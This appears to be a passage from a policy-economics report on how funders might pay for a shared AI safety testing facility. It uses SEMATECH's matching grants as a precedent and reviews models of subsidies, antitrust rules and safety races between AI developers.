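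Such a ceiling works much like the match in Chen and colleagues' model. Suppose the members together paid 100, the government paid 100, and a member paying 15 left. The others would pay 85, so the government could pay at most 85, and the budget would fall by at least 30. With a fixed grant of 100, it would fall by only 15. But federal money was capped at $100 million a year, so members could not attract more by paying above that amount themselves.

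SEMATECH could do more or less research as its budget changed, so it was not a true threshold project. It carried on after several members left, which shows that those members were not pivotal. Companies still had reasons to stay, because they had to give two years' notice before leaving and some of the benefits went only to members.

Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. When GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, most said they were too small to afford the minimum. A lower fee might have brought them in, as it did in the three-developer case. GAO was unsure it would, because the head of a firm that studied the industry had said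 companies would not pay for benefits they could get without joining. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership giving small companies access to part of the programme.

SEMATECH initially tried to keep some benefits for its members by making equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any product developed with its help. The equipment makers and the non-members both objected, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in 1991. Members kept only the right to receive new equipment first, which Irwin and Klenow say put them six to nine months ahead. The rule had conflicted with one of SEMATECH's aims, helping American equipment makers survive, because they needed customers around the world. A test facility would face a similar conflict if it kept its best safety findings from developers that had not paid.

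LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal from SEMATECH in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had stopped concentrating on better manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. SEMATECH had originally planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, but by 1991 about 48 percent was going to outside research. The Defense Department allowed the change because it paid through grants, without the fixed targets of an ordinary contract. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* counts this flexibility among SEMATECH's strengths, although the consortium also put $75 million into one equipment maker, GCA, that closed anyway.

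In Chen and colleagues' terms, the new programme lowered the stakes for the three companies that left. Stakes can therefore change after a project opens, even if the funder measured them correctly at the start. An AI testing body that keeps revising its tests could lose members in the same way, for example if it switched from testing for cyberattacks, which worry every developer, to testing for risks that concern only a few.

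### What members did when the match ended

In 1992, when the Defense Department was planning to reduce its support for SEMATECH, ten of the twelve remaining member companies said they would not pay more to make up the difference, Tech Monitor reported. Two years later, SEMATECH's board decided to give up all federal money. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) gives fiscal 1996 as the last year of funding, while Irwin and Klenow give fiscal 1997. After the subsidy ended, the members paid more than before, according to Flamm and Wang.

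The members' statements in 1992 therefore predicted their later behavior poorly. They had good reason to sound reluctant while the subsidy was under discussion, just as an AI developer has reason to understate its stake in a shared project. But their circumstances had also changed, because the American chip industry had recovered by the time the subsidy ended. The consortium later admitted foreign companies, which made up five of its thirteen members by the time Flamm and Wang wrote.

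The end of the subsidy was expected. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten understanding in 1987 that federal money would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. GAO complained that the government had never set formal criteria for stopping, and it listed several options. One was to keep the match but reduce the government's percentage every year. SEMATECH officials suggested continuing the subsidy until one of the largest members left because it no longer benefited enough. That rule would have let any of the largest members end the subsidy for everyone.

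### Would the companies have spent the money anyway?

If members were willing to pay without a subsidy, some of the public money may have replaced money they would have spent themselves. Additionality is the share of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a funder and a group of companies each put $100 million into a laboratory, and the companies would have spent $80 million on the same work without the funder. Only $120 million of the $200 million, or 60 percent, is additional.

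Companies can pay their dues to a joint project by cutting their own research, much as donors give less when somebody else gives more. So even if a shared test facility could not have opened without the funder, its budget may not all be new safety spending. A developer that pays $3 million to the facility and cuts $3 million from its own testing team has not increased its spending on safety. The shared tests may still be better than the ones they replace.

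Irwin and Klenow looked for this effect at SEMATECH. They considered two reasons why rivals might do research together. Members' total spending should rise if they are committing to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fall if they are sharing work that each would otherwise have done separately. Irwin and Klenow argue that only the first reason justifies a subsidy, because companies would share work to save money without one.

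One study compared six SEMATECH members with 65 other companies in the same industry category, using accounts from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each company's age and usual spending, and for changes across the industry, it estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. By this estimate, the six companies, which had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, spent about $300 million less on research that year than they would have if they had never joined. Members' average research spending still rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales after SEMATECH began, but the other companies' average rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

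If the estimate is right, SEMATECH's members could have paid its whole $200 million budget themselves and still come out ahead. They saved $300 million after paying dues of roughly $100 million, so their spending on separate research must have fallen by about $400 million. SEMATECH replaced that research with half the money, so each dollar in its budget was worth about $2 to the members as a group. Their stakes therefore added up to about 2, well above the 1 that a group needs to do without outside money.

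Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen companies how membership had affected their research budgets. Only five replied. Three said it had made no difference to the total, and two said it had let them spend less.

Flamm and Wang later reanalysed the data and found serious mistakes. Two sets of results had swapped labels, and one estimate that should have shown almost no effect appeared as a fall in research spending equal to about 1 percent of sales. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang kept only the manufacturers of integrated circuits and gave more weight to larger companies, they again found a fall of about 1.5 percent of sales. But the result depended on the method, and adding data up to 1998 made the estimates less precise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

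They also disputed the claim that sharing never justifies a subsidy, because shared work can make new private research worthwhile. For example, suppose two companies each need to spend 6 on the same groundwork and 5 on their own product, which will earn 10. Neither will start alone, because it would spend 11 to earn 10. If they share the groundwork, each spends only 8, so both go ahead. Total research spending rises from nothing to 16, even though the companies joined only to save money.

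Neither study can separate the effect of the match from that of the shared research, because every member benefited from both at the same time. Evidence on research subsidies in general is mixed. Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, cite studies from Israel and eastern Germany in which subsidies led companies to spend more of their own money, as well as studies that found less private spending or no change. They suggest that researchers pay more attention to the terms of each subsidy, since some encourage private spending and others discourage it.

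### Subsidising research when the government knows very little

Besanko and colleagues work out the best funding terms when a government doesn't know how likely a research project is to succeed. In their model, companies pursue a breakthrough that may be impossible. They become less hopeful the longer they go without finding it, and eventually they give up. Only the companies know how hopeful they were at the start, and the government has no basis even for a guess.

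Suppose first that a single company is doing the research, and that a breakthrough would be worth 50 to the company and 50 to the public. The company will give up too soon because it ignores the public's half. If the government reimburses half of the research costs, which is a one-to-one match, the company bears half of the cost and gets half of the benefit. It will then stop exactly when society would want it to, however hopeful it was at the start, and the government doesn't need to know anything about the project's chances.

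Suppose two companies are competing, and the winner would gain 40, the loser 10 by copying the winner, and the public 50. Each company is then tempted to slow down and let the other do the work. To remove this temptation, Besanko and colleagues add an unrestricted grant, a steady payment to each company that stops when either one succeeds. If the payments are worth 10 in total, the loser gains 10 from copying but gives up payments worth 10, so it no longer benefits from its rival's success.

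The grant also makes winning less attractive, because the winner loses its payments too and gains only 30. The government therefore has to reimburse 70 percent of research costs, which leaves each company paying 30 percent. (This unrestricted grant differs from the direct grants in Chen and colleagues' model, which go to a shared project. It goes to each company, which can spend it on anything.)

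Taxes discourage some useful work and trade, so raising a dollar may cost the public $1.25, for example. The discussion above leaves out this extra cost. Once it is included, additionality matters, because paying for research that would have happened anyway is a real loss. A company that is sure of success needs no subsidy, while a company that doubts it may need a large one, so no single offer is best for both.

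Besanko and colleagues therefore look for the offer with the best worst case. The worst case for an unrestricted grant is a hopeless project, because the government keeps paying while the companies do no research. A match costs nothing in that case, since the companies have no spending to reimburse. Only pure matches have the best worst case, and only up to a certain rate. The table gives the rates for the example.

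| Who does the research | Public money has no extra cost | Each public dollar costs $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 50% of costs | Up to 44% |
| Two competing companies | 70% of costs, plus a grant worth 10 to each | Up to 55% |
| The same two companies in a consortium | 50% of costs | Up to 44% |

The consortium needs less help because its members consider their combined gains. They no longer want to wait for each other, and they continue the research for longer than the competing companies would, even at the lower rate. A 55 percent match doesn't stop the competing companies from free riding, and they still slow down as they lose hope.

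The "best" rates in the right-hand column are the highest acceptable ones. Every lower rate, including no subsidy, passes the same test. Besanko and colleagues favour the highest rate because it does the most to prevent companies from giving up too soon.

This argument for matching differs from the one in Chen and colleagues' model, where a match works because the project loses more money when a developer leaves. Here, a match works because the government pays only when companies think the research is worth some of their own money. That makes the argument more useful for an open question, such as whether anyone can find a reliable test for deception in AI models, than for a facility that everyone knows how to build. The model behind this argument has no minimum budget. It also assumes that a consortium's members already act as one, but getting them to do so is the main difficulty for a threshold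 project.

### How funders pay for shared AI safety work

AI developers have so far pooled money mainly for research grants. The Frontier Model Forum set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as contributors, along with three philanthropic organisations and an individual donor, Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund since. The fund has paid out two rounds of grants, and the Forum announced new recipients in December 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

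The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the larger Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The institute reports that OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, when the project raised another £12 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was almost half of the new money. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, and Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) said in February that the organisers expected a second round later in the year.

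Both pools appear to be plain grants, with no published threshold or match. The Alignment Project opened before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so it did not depend on either company, but both still contributed. They may have done so for their reputation or to influence which research gets done. The sums are also small for companies of their size. A developer that gives £5.6 million for such reasons might not give ten times as much to a test facility.

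Philanthropists do use matching grants for AI safety, but to attract other donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises the foundation Good Ventures and other donors on where to give. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) said that Coefficient Giving had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage organisations to find more donors. It invited anyone giving over $250,000 a year to ask about such opportunities.

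It also described an implicit match. Many organisations want less than half of their money to come from any single source. When another donor gives such an organisation a dollar, Good Ventures can give roughly a dollar more without exceeding the limit. SEMATECH's 50 percent ceiling had the same effect. A funder can therefore create a match by limiting its own share of the budget. A 40 percent limit, for example, is equivalent to a two-thirds match, the rate that worked in the three-developer case.

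The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning comes closest to a pooled testing facility. It could depend on enough developers joining, but it is still unclear whether it will charge fixed dues, set a minimum budget or accept outside money.

| Project | Who pays | Size | Threshold | Form of outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, until the mid-1990s | Chip makers and the US government | About $200 million a year | No fixed one | Match, up to half of costs and $100 million a year |
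| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and four philanthropic backers | Over $10 million in total | None published | Plain grants |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Over £27 million in total | None published | Plain grants |
| Coefficient Giving's offers | Good Ventures and other donors | Varies | None published | Formal and implicit one-to-one matches |
| Planned standards body | Leading developers | Unknown | Likely | Unclear |

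None of these cases compares a match with a direct grant for the same project. SEMATECH had a federal match and then no federal support, but never a fixed grant of $100 million a year. Nobody knows whether the AI Safety Fund would have raised more from developers if its philanthropic backers had matched their contributions. Comparing SEMATECH with the AI funds would reveal little about the two instruments, because the projects differ in almost everything else. The cases show that rivals will pay into a joint project under either arrangement, but not which arrangement costs the funder less.

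### What antitrust law allows

Any shared project requires an agreement between rivals, and antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, such as those to fix prices or limit output. Paying into a fund for outside researchers carries little legal risk because it doesn't affect what the companies sell. Agreeing to hold back every model that fails a joint test is riskier, because rivals would be deciding together which products reach the market.

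SEMATECH benefited from the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Flamm and Wang describe as a partial antitrust exemption for registered research consortia. The Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Anyone who successfully sues a registered venture can recover only their actual losses, rather than the usual three times as much. A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. The planned AI standards body could therefore qualify while its members remained unprotected.

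SEMATECH's rules also barred it from selling chips and left members free to do any research they liked on their own. Members shared information about manufacturing methods and equipment but competed on the chips themselves. An AI testing body could likewise share test methods and accident reports, but not prices or release dates.

Economics offers a reason to treat joint safety research more leniently than other joint research. In the theory that Flamm and Wang review, rivals that set their research budgets together spend more than they would separately if each one's research greatly benefits the others, but they spend less if the benefit is small, because they no longer have to keep up with each other. Safety testing probably benefits rivals greatly, since every developer gains when another avoids a serious accident. Research on making models more capable is more likely to benefit rivals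 only a little, so a joint body has a stronger case for lenient treatment if it stays out of that work.

Excluding firms can also cause problems. SEMATECH's minimum dues kept out small firms, and in 1988 it rejected a Japanese applicant, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi's American subsidiary and Flamm and Wang as NEC. Companies outside SEMATECH could still sell chips. But if customers came to insist on a certificate from an AI testing body, a start-up that could not afford the fee might lose its market to the body's founders. Lower fees for small developers would reduce this risk and bring in more members.

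Legal permission to cooperate can also save a funder money. In the example from Besanko and colleagues, allowing two competitors to form a consortium lowers the highest match rate from 55 to 44 percent and leads to more research. So before offering money, a government could help a shared safety project by stating which agreements it will allow. A charity cannot give that assurance, but it can set the fees and conditions itself, so the developers have less to negotiate among themselves.

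## Does competition between AI developers upset the comparison?

The analysis so far assumes that each developer cares only about its own money and what the facility is worth to it. But AI developers are also rivals, and a developer may lose customers if the facility improves a rival's models. Outside money can also indirectly fund the race between developers, if it frees funds that a developer then spends on more capable models. Chen and colleagues leave out both effects. Recent models of AI competition include such effects, but they have no funding threshold and do not compare a match with a direct grant, so applying them to a shared facility requires inference.

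### When a rival's gain is a developer's loss

Suppose each developer loses 12.5 cents for every dollar that a rival gains. Under the two-thirds match, the facility has a budget of 15 and is worth 3 to each developer. A developer's two rivals gain 6 between them, so it loses 0.75 and gets 2.25 in return for its fee of 3. Competition in effect cuts its stake from 0.2 to 0.15.

The match of 6 then no longer works. At a stake of 0.15, the cheapest match costs 14, compared with 11 for paying outright. Even mild competition can make paying outright cheaper, because the match costs more than 11 once each developer loses more than about 6 cents for every dollar a rival gains.

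If the stakes start higher, competition raises the funder's cost equally for matching grants and direct subsidies. The same degree of competition cuts a stake of 0.3 to 0.225, which raises the cost of each from 2 to about 4.3.

A refund clause could undo much of this damage. Without one, a developer that refuses to pay keeps its 3 while its rivals lose theirs. The clause would return a total of 6 to the rivals, which they could use to compete with the developer that refused. If each of those dollars also costs the developer that refused 12.5 cents, it ends with 2.25, the same as if it had joined, and the match of 6 works again. In Chen and colleagues' original game, where developers don't compete, a refund doesn't affect whether a coalition is stable. But the clause would not help if the rivals had plenty of cash, because they would compete just as hard without the refund.

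### When one developer's accident hurts them all

Competition can also increase how much a developer gains from the facility. A serious accident at one company could frighten away every company's customers or lead governments to restrict the whole industry, so a developer can benefit when the facility prevents accidents at its rivals.

If that protection is worth 10 cents to each developer for every dollar in the facility, their stakes rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and a match and a grant each cost 2. If competition also takes away 5 cents, the stakes are 0.25 and each costs 3. The balance between the two effects probably depends on what the facility tests. Tests for rare disasters protect everyone, while tests that make a chatbot more reliable mostly help its maker win customers.

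In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms in a race. They ask when firms would slow down without government intervention. This question drew attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support.

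In the model, each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of full speed. While the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's technology improves.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge advance only as fast as that knowledge does. If one firm is behind in the pacing case, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to slow down and let it catch up.

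Whether pacing or racing can last depends on the disaster risk. In several of their illustrations, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the risk per unit of time is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety knowledge, pacing is an equilibrium when that risk is at least (1 − g) × (2 − 1), and racing is an equilibrium when it is at most (1 − g) × 2. The table applies these formulas to three speeds of safety progress.

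| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing possible at a risk of | Racing possible up to a risk of | What can last at a risk of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 or more | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 or more | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 or more | 0.2 | Pacing only |

At low risk, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so pacing breaks down. In the middle row, both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, since its rival may keep racing. The developers in the threshold project face the same problem when each expects the others not to pay.

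This model assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed and that nobody pays for that progress. If a shared facility sped it up, firms that would otherwise race might be able to pace themselves. Each developer would then gain from its rivals' restraint as well as from the tests, so it would matter more whether the project succeeded. It is unknown how much an $11 million facility could change the speed.

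A facility might also help by revealing rivals' progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only when a model is deployed. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, so at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay before rivals see progress is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. A shared testing body that saw models well before release could do the same if it told members how advanced those models were.

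### How developers divide resources between safety and performance

Competition affects how much safety work developers choose to do on their own. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom and recommends collaboration on safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar result in models of such competition. It cites one model in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

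Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out how a subsidy changes the choice. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power that go to performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves the results. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves.

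A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. If there is a disaster, nobody collects the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and developers respond to a lower price by doubling the computing power they use for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the gain in performance lowers the odds by more than the extra safety work raises them.

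A subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety, unless it is very large. With a big enough subsidy, the developer's rivals can barely compete, so it no longer has to concentrate on performance and can maintain a high level of safety. This result depends on the prize having a fixed value. Such a large subsidy to one developer would also be an odd policy for a funder trying to get several rivals to share a project.

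For moderate subsidies, the best recipient depends on how the developers differ and on who can cause a disaster. For two developers, the table shows whose subsidy leads to more safety.

| How the developers differ | If either can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One is better at improving performance | The weaker one if θ is low, the stronger one if θ is high | The stronger one, unless better performance makes safety much easier |
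| One believes safety is much harder to achieve | No general rule | The one that believes it is harder |
| One expects to lose more in a disaster | The one that expects to lose less if θ is low; otherwise it varies | Much the same, with some exceptions |

When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and a wider lead takes some pressure off the stronger one. At the highest values of θ in the example, giving no subsidy is safer than subsidising either developer.

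Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an earlier blog post on the same model, Jensen explains that when a cautious developer has a cost advantage, its rival often takes more risks to stay in the race instead of giving up. If the less cautious developer gets the subsidy, it feels less pressure to compete on performance, and the cautious one sacrifices less safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues do find a case for helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes a disaster more likely.

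These findings come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values. They held in every case tested but have not been proven in general. They also concern the price of computing power, whereas the participation subsidy in the three-developer case is a fixed sum. A fixed sum would change nothing in this model, because developers already buy as much computing power as they find worthwhile. Cheap machine time at the facility would be closer to the subsidy that Jensen and colleagues study, so a funder should make sure that developers can use the machines only for safety tests.

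### Subsidies with conditions, and penalties

In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises later work with the same co-authors on three ways to target the money better. A funder could subsidise only safety research, or it could subsidise all of a developer's spending if an auditor certified that the developer's plans met a set level of safety. Or a regulator could penalise developers that fell short of that level.

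All three generally do more for safety than cheap computing power that developers can use as they like. Certification and penalties can also be much more effective than a subsidy for safety research, in both safety and cost. Money for safety research may replace what a developer would have spent anyway, whereas certification depends on how safe an auditor judges the developer will be after it receives the subsidy. A developer that was careful beforehand therefore doesn't qualify if the money would make it reckless.

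Developers might even welcome penalties. Each may prefer that everyone be careful, but still cut corners because it fears the others will. A penalty large enough to deter all of them removes that fear.

The "threshold" in this work is a level of safety for each developer, not a sum that a group has to raise. A funder could still use this idea by paying a participation subsidy only to developers that also meet a safety standard. The condition might discourage some developers from joining, and a charity cannot fine those that refuse.

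*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers what would happen if governments required AI developers to buy insurance from a company the developers owned together. This would in effect force the developers into a joint venture on safety research. The funder would no longer have to persuade anyone to join, so the choice between a matching grant and a direct subsidy would matter much less.

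### Who cuts back when somebody else pays?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it. For example, travel agencies might use the model to answer customers' questions, and lose business if it gives bad legal advice. The provider can pay for safety training that helps all the agencies, and each agency can pay for more training that helps only itself.

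Competition among the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates don't reflect the full benefit to the agencies. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so they don't reach such a deal.

When the provider does more safety work, the agencies do less. Suppose each agency wants 10 units of safety training in total and the provider supplies 4, so the agency adds 6. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 7, the agency adds only 3 and the total is still 10. Subsidizing the agencies works better here because it makes each unit cheaper for them. If doubling training halves accidents, paying half the agencies' training costs raises the total they want from 10 to about 14. A subsidy to the provider raises the total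 only once the agencies have stopped paying for training themselves.

Tsoy also considers audits and fines. Both can increase safety without a subsidy, but they reduce the companies' profits. Very strict rules could also drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using its model. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but need public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

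The subsidies in this model lower the cost of each unit of safety work, so they resemble a match without a threshold. The model has no fixed grant to compare them with. A shared facility is like the provider in the model because its work benefits every developer. Since developers may cut their own testing when they join, the facility should do more good by running tests that no developer would pay for alone.

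Rules can shift the burden in the same way. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a general AI developer and a specialist that adapts its model, for example for use in medicine. Both can add to the product's safety, and they share the revenue. The table works through two of their examples, assuming the companies split revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

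| Minimum safety standard | General developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general model and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the product was already safer than that without a rule. The standard guarantees that the specialist will do the work, so the general developer stops contributing, and the specialist then does just enough to comply. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of their model, some weak standard has this effect however the companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

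Binding both companies to higher standards doubles safety and leaves both better off. Without the rule, neither could rely on the other to keep a promise to do more. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak standards backfire, and attributes the difference partly to their assuming simpler costs and leaving out competition between specialists.

Laufer and colleagues model standards, not subsidies, so their results don't favour either a match or a grant. But they suggest that a funder should avoid conditions that bind only some developers. For instance, if the founders required one company to cover any shortfall, the others would have less reason to pay. An all-or-nothing grant that requires every developer to join is closer to the rule in their model that binds both companies.

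### Does the money end up in the race?

Safety research can also help developers build more capable systems. For example, a method for finding out why a model makes mistakes may also show developers how to improve its performance. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) examines how much of this leakage from safety into capabilities a safety fund can tolerate.

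Kapelko proposes an organisation that would fund safety research by charging AI labs a fee for arranging deals between them. It would find labs that could gain by sharing computing power or data. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two labs, but arranging it themselves would cost 6, leaving them 4. If the organisation arranges it for a fee of 4, they keep 6. Cooperation also speeds up the race, so the fee should equal the expected harm from that extra speed. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

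The proposal builds on Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two identical competitors in which safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If a disaster would be harmful enough, there is a "suicide region" in which each competitor rushes to release its system for fear of losing, even though releasing it has a negative expected payoff. Kapelko lets the fees speed up safety research and proves that the region eventually disappears if leakage is small enough. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait for this by only about 30 percent.

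If too much money leaks, safety research cannot win the race, however many deals are made. The limit depends on how much a leaked dollar speeds up the race compared with how much a dollar of real safety research helps. The fund fails once half of its money leaks if the two effects are equally strong, or once a quarter leaks if the leaked dollar has three times the effect. Under a stricter way of calculating safety, any leakage makes a very large fund counterproductive. Kapelko therefore wants the organisation to pay only for projects whose results do not closely track general capability, although there is no agreed way to measure this for some kinds of research.

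Kapelko's fund has no minimum budget, because even the first deal pays for some useful research if leakage is low. But it needs a minimum flow of deals to stay ahead of the most capable lab. The labs pay fees for a service they want, so there is no choice to make between a match and a grant.

Leakage matters to this question in the three-developer case. The table assumes that a fifth of the facility's budget ends up improving capabilities, so the larger facility under the match, 15 instead of 11, adds more to capabilities. But if the funder pays outright, the developers keep their 9 and may spend some of it on the race.

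| Share of the 9 that developers would spend on the race | Added to the race if the funder pays 11 outright | Added to the race with the match of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11.2 | 3 |
| A tenth | 3.1 | 3 |
| None | 2.2 | 3 |

A large company with ample cash is probably close to the last row, since it already spends as much on the race as it thinks worthwhile. For such companies, the match adds slightly more to the race because it produces a bigger facility. A start-up short of money is closer to the first row, so the match is most effective at keeping money out of the race when small developers pay the fees.
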